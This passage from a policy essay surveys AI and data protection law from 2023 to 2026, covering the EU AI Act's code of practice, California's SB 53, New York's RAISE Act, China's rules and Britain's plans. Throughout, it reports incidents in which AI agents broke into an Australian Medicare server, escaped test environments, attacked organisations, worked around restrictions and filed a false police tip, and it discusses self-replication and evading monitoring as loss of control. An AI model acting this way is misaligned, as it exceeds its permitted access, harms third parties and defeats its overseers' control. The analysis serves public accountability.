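The Garante had restricted another chatbot in early February 2023, almost two months before the ChatGPT order. The American company Luka makes Replika, a chatbot that plays a virtual friend or romantic partner. Journalists had reported that it sent sexual messages to children, and critics worried that lonely or fragile users would become dependent on it. The Garante cited some of these dangers to justify acting urgently, but its legal objections were about data. Luka did not check users' ages, and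 it could not rely on a contract to process children's data, because children in Italy cannot validly make one. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka 5 million euros for lacking a proper legal basis, a clear privacy policy and effective age checks.

The age checks addressed fears about children fairly directly, but the fear of dependence was harder to fit into data protection law. If a lonely adult reads a clear notice, agrees to everything and then talks to Replika for six hours a day, the company may still have complied fully with the law.

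In January 2025, a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and investors wiped almost 600 billion dollars off the value of the chipmaker Nvidia in one day. Western politicians worried about Chinese competition, censored answers and spying. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what data it collected, where it stored them and on what legal basis. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante disagreed and banned it from processing Italian users' data.

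This dealt with part of the worry about spying, because DeepSeek stored users' conversations in China. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content for the same reason. But DeepSeek had also published its model for anyone to download, so an Italian firm could still run the model on its own computers and get the same censored answers without sending conversations to China.

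### Does a model contain personal data?

Data protection authorities needed to know whether the law covers a finished model as well as the data used to train it. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a large language model stores no personal data, because it keeps only numerical relationships between fragments of words. However, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini had already extracted hundreds of passages that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, had memorised in training, including some with names, phone numbers and email addresses.

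Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, and in December 2024 the Board answered that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the case. The model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anybody could identify people from the model itself or that a user could get personal data out by asking questions, taking into account all the means that someone could reasonably be expected to use. The developer has to document why it believes the model meets this test, for example by recording how it filtered the training data and how well the model withstood attempts to extract personal data.

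The Board also accepted that a company can sometimes train a model without asking for consent, by relying on its legitimate interests. The company must have a lawful and specific interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. A court in Cologne applied this kind of test in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could object.

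If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine the company or, in a serious case, order it to delete the model. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, even if the company collected the training data unlawfully. The authority can still punish the company for collecting the data.

The test does not measure how dangerous a model is. With some effort, a user might get a small recipe-writing program trained on a cooking forum to reveal a forum member's phone number. Another program, trained only on chemical formulas and laboratory measurements, might give working instructions for making a nerve agent. Data protection law would cover the recipe program and could in principle lead to its deletion, but it would not cover the nerve agent program.

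### The omnibus proposal

The Digital Omnibus would change both the definition of personal data and the rules on training.

There has long been disagreement about who must be able to identify a person for information to count as personal data. Under the proposal, information would be personal data only for an organisation with reasonable means of identifying the person. For example, a hospital might replace 5,000 patients' names with codes and send the records to an AI company, while keeping the list that links codes to names. The records would remain personal data for the hospital but not for the company, provided the company had no reasonable means of finding out who the patients were. The company could then train a model on them without a legal ground under the GDPR.

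The Commission presented this as a clarification of recent judgments. In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice had ruled that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who receives them. Critics think the proposal goes further than the Court did. An advertising company that tracks people by their phones' codes might claim that it cannot identify anyone, even though it can show each person different advertisements. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators to drop the change.

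The proposal would write into the GDPR that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, unless another law requires consent. They would still have to weigh people's interests, use no more data than necessary and give everyone an unconditional right to object. This would mostly confirm the Board's 2024 opinion, but putting it in statute would give companies more legal certainty.

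A second change would matter more, because web pages contain many details about illness, religion and sexuality, which the GDPR normally bars companies from using. The proposal would tolerate such details if they remained in the training data despite a company's efforts to keep them out. The company would have to remove any it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop the model from revealing them. Without an exception like this, almost any model trained on the open web is legally doubtful. The weakness is that companies would usually decide how much effort was disproportionate.

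Member states rejected the new definition in October 2026, and the package was still not law in early December.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the available facts suggest that it took no personal data. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

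Early on 19 June the agent tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then found a way to make the server for the statistics website of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, run its commands without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by writing to an email address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent.

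Australia's data breach rules apply when a breach is likely to cause serious harm to the people whose information it exposes, according to *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*, published by the privacy regulator, the OAIC. The regulator received 1,205 notifications in 2025. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information. The website published totals, such as Medicare's spending on a service. Most of the important questions about the incident had little to do with privacy.

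| Question | Law that required an answer | What emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent obtain information about identifiable people? | Privacy law | OpenAI found no evidence that it did |
| Was serious harm to those people likely? | Privacy law | Apparently not, since none were identified |
| Did a person knowingly cause the unauthorised access? | Criminal law | The prime minister avoided the question of whether OpenAI had broken the law |
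| Why did the agent break into a second website after failing at the first? | None specifically | Not established publicly |
| Should OpenAI have given such an agent access to the internet? | None specifically | OpenAI apologised and tightened its controls |
| How soon must a developer report what its agent did? | None specifically | OpenAI took 29 days after documenting the incident |

If the agent had copied 200 patients' files, the government would have had to assess the harm and warn the patients, and the privacy regulator could have investigated how well the government had protected the site. But the duty to report would have fallen mainly on the agency that held the records. Even a complete investigation of that agency's security would not have explained why the agent looked for a way in.

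The public discussion still moved towards personal data. Within days of the news, Weisenberger's (2026) *AI intrusions. Australia lags the world in safeguarding personal data* used the incident to argue for better protection of Australians' information. That may be needed for other reasons, since the regulator's figures show plenty of ordinary breaches. A draft privacy bill, described in iTnews' *Privacy Act overhaul to tighten 72-hour breach reporting deadline*, would set a strict deadline for reporting them. It would probably not have made OpenAI report sooner, because the deadline applies only to personal data breaches and no personal data had leaked.

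Criminal law was also hard to apply to the incident. The Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. An AI agent cannot be a defendant, and OpenAI's staff seem to have learned about the break-in only afterwards. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The government's advisers suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

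Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he said its direct effects were minor. In November 2026 his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. It also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider making it compulsory to report, within a fixed time, when an AI system behaves in ways its developer did not intend. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no duty and set no starting date. The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

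## What the first AI safety laws regulate, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, two months after an open letter called for a pause in AI training, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No legislature ordered a pause. The EU, California and New York have since passed laws that require developers of the largest models to assess the dangers, write down how they will deal with them, and report serious incidents to a public authority. China regulated chatbots earlier, but mainly to control the content they produce.

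### From Bletchley to company policies

In November 2023 Britain invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park to discuss AI misuse, loss of control and harm to society. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Before the summit, the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* explains. That request had more lasting effects than the declaration. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write frameworks setting out which risks they would not accept and how they would avoid them.

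These company policies became the core of the later laws. In 2025 California's legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. It therefore required companies, under threat of a penalty, to do what most of the big ones already did. Companies could meet these duties and stay in business, as they could with the record-keeping rules of the 1970s.

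### A threshold made of computing power

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring staff or running a power grid. It had no rules for models with many possible uses, and ChatGPT made that gap obvious. In late 2023 the European Parliament wanted binding duties for the developers of such models, while France, Germany and Italy wanted the developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise put a few broad duties into the Act and left the detail to a code of practice. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

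The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose AI models apply to those with systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most capable models. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A developer running 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would pass that threshold in about eleven and a half days. Passing 10^26, the threshold in California and New York, would take about 116 days.

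Nobody can tell from a half-trained model how dangerous it will be, but the developer knows how many chips it is using and for how long, and an official can check. Like the 250-point fall that halted share trading after 1988, the threshold is useful because it can be measured. Its weakness is that it measures the computing used in training rather than the model's danger. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might be above the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to act. The Commission can change the number without a new law, and it can add a model below the threshold if that model is just as capable as those above it. The Commission's *General-purpose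 AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the threshold as under review.

### What the code of practice asks of a developer

*Article 55* of the AI Act sets out four main duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter of March 2023, now runs a website that explains the Act and includes a copy of the article.

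Loss of control appears by name in the code of practice but not in the article. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or in some other way. Most of the relevant developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to examine four risks for every model in the group:

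- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of what people believe or do

The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed among the possible causes. Wiener had described the core of this danger 65 years earlier. The code also mentions concentration of power, but only as one of many examples that a developer should draw on when looking for further risks.

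Suppose a developer called Halden wants to release a new model. For the risk of loss of control, it has to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Halden decides that the risk becomes unacceptable once a model can complete half of a set of test tasks about copying itself to other computers. Because tests can underestimate a model, it subtracts a safety margin of ten percentage points, which lowers the limit to 40 percent. Its new model completes 35 percent, so Halden may release it. At 45 percent, Halden would have had to hold back the release, add safeguards and assess the model again.

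Halden chose the 50 percent, the ten points and most of the tasks. A rival with a 30 percent limit would have to stop with the same model. But Halden must justify its choices in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include the test results, at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test, and any available reports by outside testers. Officials can challenge a lax limit, but the report is normally due by the day of release, so customers will often already be using the model when they do.

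The code of practice therefore shares the weakness Rule found in privacy codes, which largely let organisations set their own limits. There is a decent argument for letting them do so, since nobody knows at what score a model becomes dangerous, and a figure legislators fixed in 2025 would probably have been out of date by 2026.

The code sets more exact deadlines. A developer must send its first report within a fixed number of days of learning that its model was involved in an incident.

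| What the incident caused | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 |

The deadline for reporting a power cut is shorter than the one for reporting a death, presumably because a failing grid can still get worse. For comparison, OpenAI took 29 days after documenting the Medicare break-in to tell the Australian government.

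### The part the EU postponed

Other parts of the AI Act have been delayed. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules on high-risk AI systems were due to apply. The rules for AI that helps to decide who gets a job, a school place or a public service will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028. The amendment was meant to give businesses more time, because many of the technical standards were unfinished. It also widened the AI Office's powers.

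The postponed rules on jobs and services address much the same worry as Article 22 of the GDPR, that machines will judge people. The rules on catastrophic harm were not delayed. This is nearly the reverse of the 1970s, when legislators dealt with decisions about individuals and put off the larger dangers. One reason is that thousands of ordinary firms use AI for hiring or lending and would have had to prepare for the high-risk rules, while only a handful of developers train the largest models, and most of those had already signed the code.

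### California drops the off switch

California first attempted a stronger law, SB 1047, in 2024. Before training a large model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it judged models by their size and cost although smaller models could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

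SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It still covers models based on their size, but it places no general duty on developers to be able to switch them off. Such a duty would have addressed Norbert Wiener's fear more directly than any US law now in force, though he did not think an off switch was enough.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later retraining. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and they must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their own use of models they have not released.

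Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to 1 million dollars for each violation. A company with annual revenue of 500 million dollars takes in that much in about 17 hours, and one with 20 billion does so in less than half an hour.

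Under the demanding definition of "catastrophic risk," a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count. The Privacy Act of 1974 gave intelligence and law enforcement agencies similarly generous treatment.

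Suppose a model copies itself onto rented servers in five countries, and its developer needs a month to find and delete the copies, but nobody is hurt. California counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies when somebody removes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The developer would have to report the copying if the model had deceived it to get past its monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, the developer probably would not have to report it. Under the EU code, the copying alone would be a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer would have to report within five days.

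Apollo Research, a group that studies AI deception and loss of control, notes that the term now appears in both texts, although policymakers have no shared understanding of it. The case of the escaped model shows why a shared understanding matters.

### New York drops a ban

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred a large developer from releasing a model if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

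The objection was reasonable. Like a rule that factories shall not harm the town, a ban on unreasonable risk is vague, and a court would have to work out what it meant for each model. But Hochul and the legislators removed the ban instead of making it more precise. They adopted California's thresholds and much of its wording, and the final version of March 2026 lets the developer decide whether to release a model.

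New York's law is stricter than California's in some respects, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports and can add further requirements. Large, privately held developers must tell the office who owns 5 percent or more of the company. The attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, but citizens have no right to sue under the law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

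### Washington against the states

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

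When New York finished its law in spring 2026, Congress had passed nothing comparable. One bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, does mention loss of control. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in 2025. It would require developers to put their most advanced models through a federal testing programme before release, which would come close to licensing.

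### China checks the answers

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under technical guidance from 2024, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions and must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The tests cover risks such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, but political content is first on the list. The regulator can suspend a service, and companies also face fines under older laws, including China's data protection law.

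These rules respond to a government's fear of losing control over information. The fear of losing control over AI itself has so far appeared mostly in plans. A non-binding safety framework from September 2025 includes preventing loss of control among its principles. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks but sets no test for developers. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It is unusual for such an official publication to go that far, but China has not yet imposed a legal duty based on that warning.

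| | EU | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2023 |
| Trigger | Presumed above 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Public service that could influence opinion |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Same, with faster reports | Pass a security assessment and register |
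| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Suspension; fines under older laws |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | Office in the financial regulator, attorney general | Cyberspace Administration |
| Main fears | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Same as California | Harmful or politically unwelcome content |

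### New fears and familiar duties

These laws depart from the pattern of the 1970s by addressing loss of control. HEW's committee dismissed the idea of computers taking over in 1973, and few specialists objected. In 2023 the warning came from the people who ran the leading AI companies and from some of the scientists who had invented the methods those companies used, so legislators could not easily dismiss it as ignorance. But the EU code is voluntary, and California and New York count a loss of control only when it comes with deaths, injuries or some other sign of catastrophe.

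Unlike data protection law, these laws also apply when there is no personal record or victim. Marta Novak could demand her file from the gym, but nobody has a similar right to a model's full test results. The American laws rely on companies to report themselves, and California also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. An engineer who sees a model get around its monitoring may be the only person able to complain. The drafters of the code's safety chapter thought Europe's protections for such employees had gaps and asked the AI Office to open a special reporting channel.

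Legislators also expected that SB 53's definitions might need to change. Unlike the Privacy Act, the law requires a state department to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update them.

The first AI safety laws, especially the American ones, mostly impose familiar duties to write, publish and report. If a Californian developer's safety framework promises that outside experts will test every model for two weeks, and the company releases a model after three days of testing, it has broken the law. If the framework had promised outside tests "where appropriate", the company would probably have been safe. Because the law enforces a company's own promises, precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. Publication may encourage precision, because customers, journalists and rivals can compare the frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must also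 publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Four of the EU code's ten commitments are about frameworks, reports and records, but others require developers to build in safeguards, protect their models against theft and hold back any model whose risks they judge unacceptable. The code also covers how companies organise themselves. For example, it describes an acceptable division of responsibilities in which the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products.

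Neither the EU nor the American states require developers to get a public authority's permission. European data protection law took several decades to move from licensing to having companies keep their own records, whereas Western AI law started with record-keeping. China's registration scheme is closer to the licensing system Sweden introduced in 1973, though Chinese officials look for different dangers.

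### The Commission's first cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. Under *Article 101*, it must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before fining it, and the EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 600 million, and one with a turnover of 100 million up to 15 million.

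The European Commission said beforehand that after August the AI Office would still prefer to hold technical talks with developers about their risk assessments, as it had for the past year, and would keep its formal powers in reserve. This is practical when there are so few companies. Sweden's Data Inspection Board had a year to deal with an estimated 4,000 existing files, while the code's drafters wanted 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit for at most 15 developers, or about seven officials for each developer. However, officials who talk to the same few companies every month may become reluctant to punish them.

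Two incidents soon tested this approach. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter an investigation, though in the Commission's own terms it had not yet reached that stage.

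Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research.

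Italy's Garante took ten days in 2023 to stop ChatGPT from using Italians' data. The Commission had not opened a formal case five months after OpenAI's disclosure. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission's powers began only in August and the Garante's later fine failed in court partly over who had the authority to impose it. A careful start may produce a decision that survives an appeal, but speed matters more when the danger is a system that can act on its own.

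### Britain's institute and its compact

Britain hosted the Bletchley summit but has passed no AI safety law. The AI Safety Institute, which the government set up at the time of the summit, tests models but cannot compel developers to cooperate. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

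The change was a clear case of selection, because harm to society had been one of the summit's three subjects. The new name also suggests human attackers more than runaway machines. But the institute kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research into alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The government narrowed the institute's work mainly by removing the most politically divisive subjects.

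On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A British AI bill would apparently come after the international principles.

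The European and American laws already include disclosure requirements and weaker provisions for independent checks, but no general duty to keep humans in control. That principle is as broad as the opening statement of the French act of 1978, that computing must serve every citizen. Principles that bind nobody can still be useful, as the OECD's privacy guidelines were, but several countries already had data protection laws when the OECD wrote them. Britain has no AI safety statute to offer as a model, and Burnham's proposal does not specify what a developer would have to do once it could no longer control its system.

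## AI risks that the new laws do not reach

The AI safety laws of the EU, California and New York apply to companies that train the largest models. Most duties concern a model that a company is about to release or a harmful event it must report. Seven risks fall wholly or partly outside these laws, because there is no release or reportable event, or because the laws exempt the people responsible.

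### Testing and internal use

Developers use new models internally before selling them. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. A company can also keep a model for its own use permanently. Staff often give such a model tools, passwords and an internet connection so it can complete tasks alone. If it then enters someone else's computer, the victim may not know that the model exists.

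Companies disclosed a series of such cases in 2026. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In September, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reported on an attack that had stayed secret for weeks. Google said the same month that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test.

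Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) identifies one case as a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, but called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

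Anthropic judged that the October cases had minimal real-world effects and were less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July. It wrote that Claude's actions in the earlier incidents were misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models pursued no aim beyond the exercises they had been given and in some cases tried to stop the task. Anthropic was judging its own product, and even if its judgements are right, they do not settle who should be told about such incidents or how soon.

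Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts an AI model on the market or into service. A separate exemption covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Take Halden, the imaginary developer from the previous section. On Pistillo's reading, the Act would apply to its model roughly as follows:

| What Halden does | Does the Act apply? |
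|---|---|
| Tests the model in its laboratory in March | No |
| Lets lawyers in its Dublin office review contracts with it in April | Arguably yes, because Halden has put it into service for its own use in the EU |
| Lets scientists use a version built only for research in May | Arguably no |
| Sells it to the public in September | Yes |

If an AI model escaped during testing and broke into a hospital's computers, it is disputed whether the EU AI Act would apply. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a lawyer who thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service. A European Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could act once a model escaped and affected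 the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Commission also argues that the duties cover a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", as it told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. This argument is strongest for a model that the company later sells, because the Act then plainly covers the model, and the duty to reduce its risks can extend back to its development. The argument is weaker for a model that never leaves the company. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it does not fit an accidental escape well.

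Scannell's reading is closer to the words of the exemption, while the Commission's is closer to the purpose of the Act. The Commission has already acted on its view by acknowledging that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the reporting duty applies only to providers with a model on the market, and that the Hugging Face breach probably fell outside it. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

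California's law is clearer because it explicitly covers internal use, but it usually does not require developers to report a break-in that injures nobody. Regulators also cannot easily check whether a developer is meeting its duties when its models are hard to monitor.

A simple remedy would be to require developers to report serious incidents whether or not the model is on sale. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Developers would lose some secrecy, and small laboratories would need an exemption because the paperwork would overwhelm them. Stricter rules could restrict internet access until a company has fixed a known problem. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic voluntarily cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Such a rule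 therefore seems feasible, though tests on a closed network are less realistic.

Other laws may cover some of these risks. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime statute over the Hugging Face breach, though OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. EU product liability law may help people who suffer damage, but a manufacturer can argue that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. A lawsuit can compensate a victim, but future victims get no warning if nobody outside the company knows what happened.

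### AI that speeds up AI research

A model that can write code and run experiments can help its developer build the next model sooner. That model is a better assistant, so the one after it may arrive even sooner. I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, though human researchers are still part of it today. The loop is dangerous partly because it leaves people less time to respond. If two years of progress happen in one, a law that officials review every year is in effect reviewed half as often, and a developer has less time to understand one model before using the next.

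The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

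Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it.

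Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. That reason is sensible, since helping them do so could worsen the problem METR was measuring. But without the evidence, nobody outside can check the main conclusion.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose a company used to make 100 units of progress a year, 40 from more computing power and 60 from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, it still contributes 40 units, so doubling the total to 200 requires 160 from methods, about 2.7 times as many as before. Better methods depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If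 the two matter equally and only the researchers' work increases, it has to increase by a factor of 2.7 squared, or about 7. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because the easy discoveries are made first and later ones take more work.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If better methods had contributed 80 of the original 100 units, they would now have to contribute 180, and the same reasoning would give a factor of about 5. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

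None of the laws in the EU, California, New York or China has requirements that take effect when AI progress reaches a certain pace. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk and requires developers who sign it to report how they use a model to build other models. But the code is based on what each model can do, so a company can comply even if its pace of progress doubles, as long as it judges each model acceptable.

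Anthropic's own safety policy contains such a trigger. It applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. The policy is voluntary, so Anthropic can change it, and California could enforce the trigger only if Anthropic also put it in the framework that the state requires it to publish and follow.

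Legislators could require developers to report their rate of progress to a regulator and undergo an outside assessment when it doubles. Measurement would be the main difficulty. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic would fall on either side of a legal limit of 2, depending on the method of analysis. The stock exchanges could halt trading after a 250-point fall because everyone could see the index, whereas a developer chooses its own benchmarks and sees the results first. A regulator could set the method in advance, but it would need to replace the benchmarks regularly because the best models already score near the top of many of them.

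### Decisions handed over bit by bit

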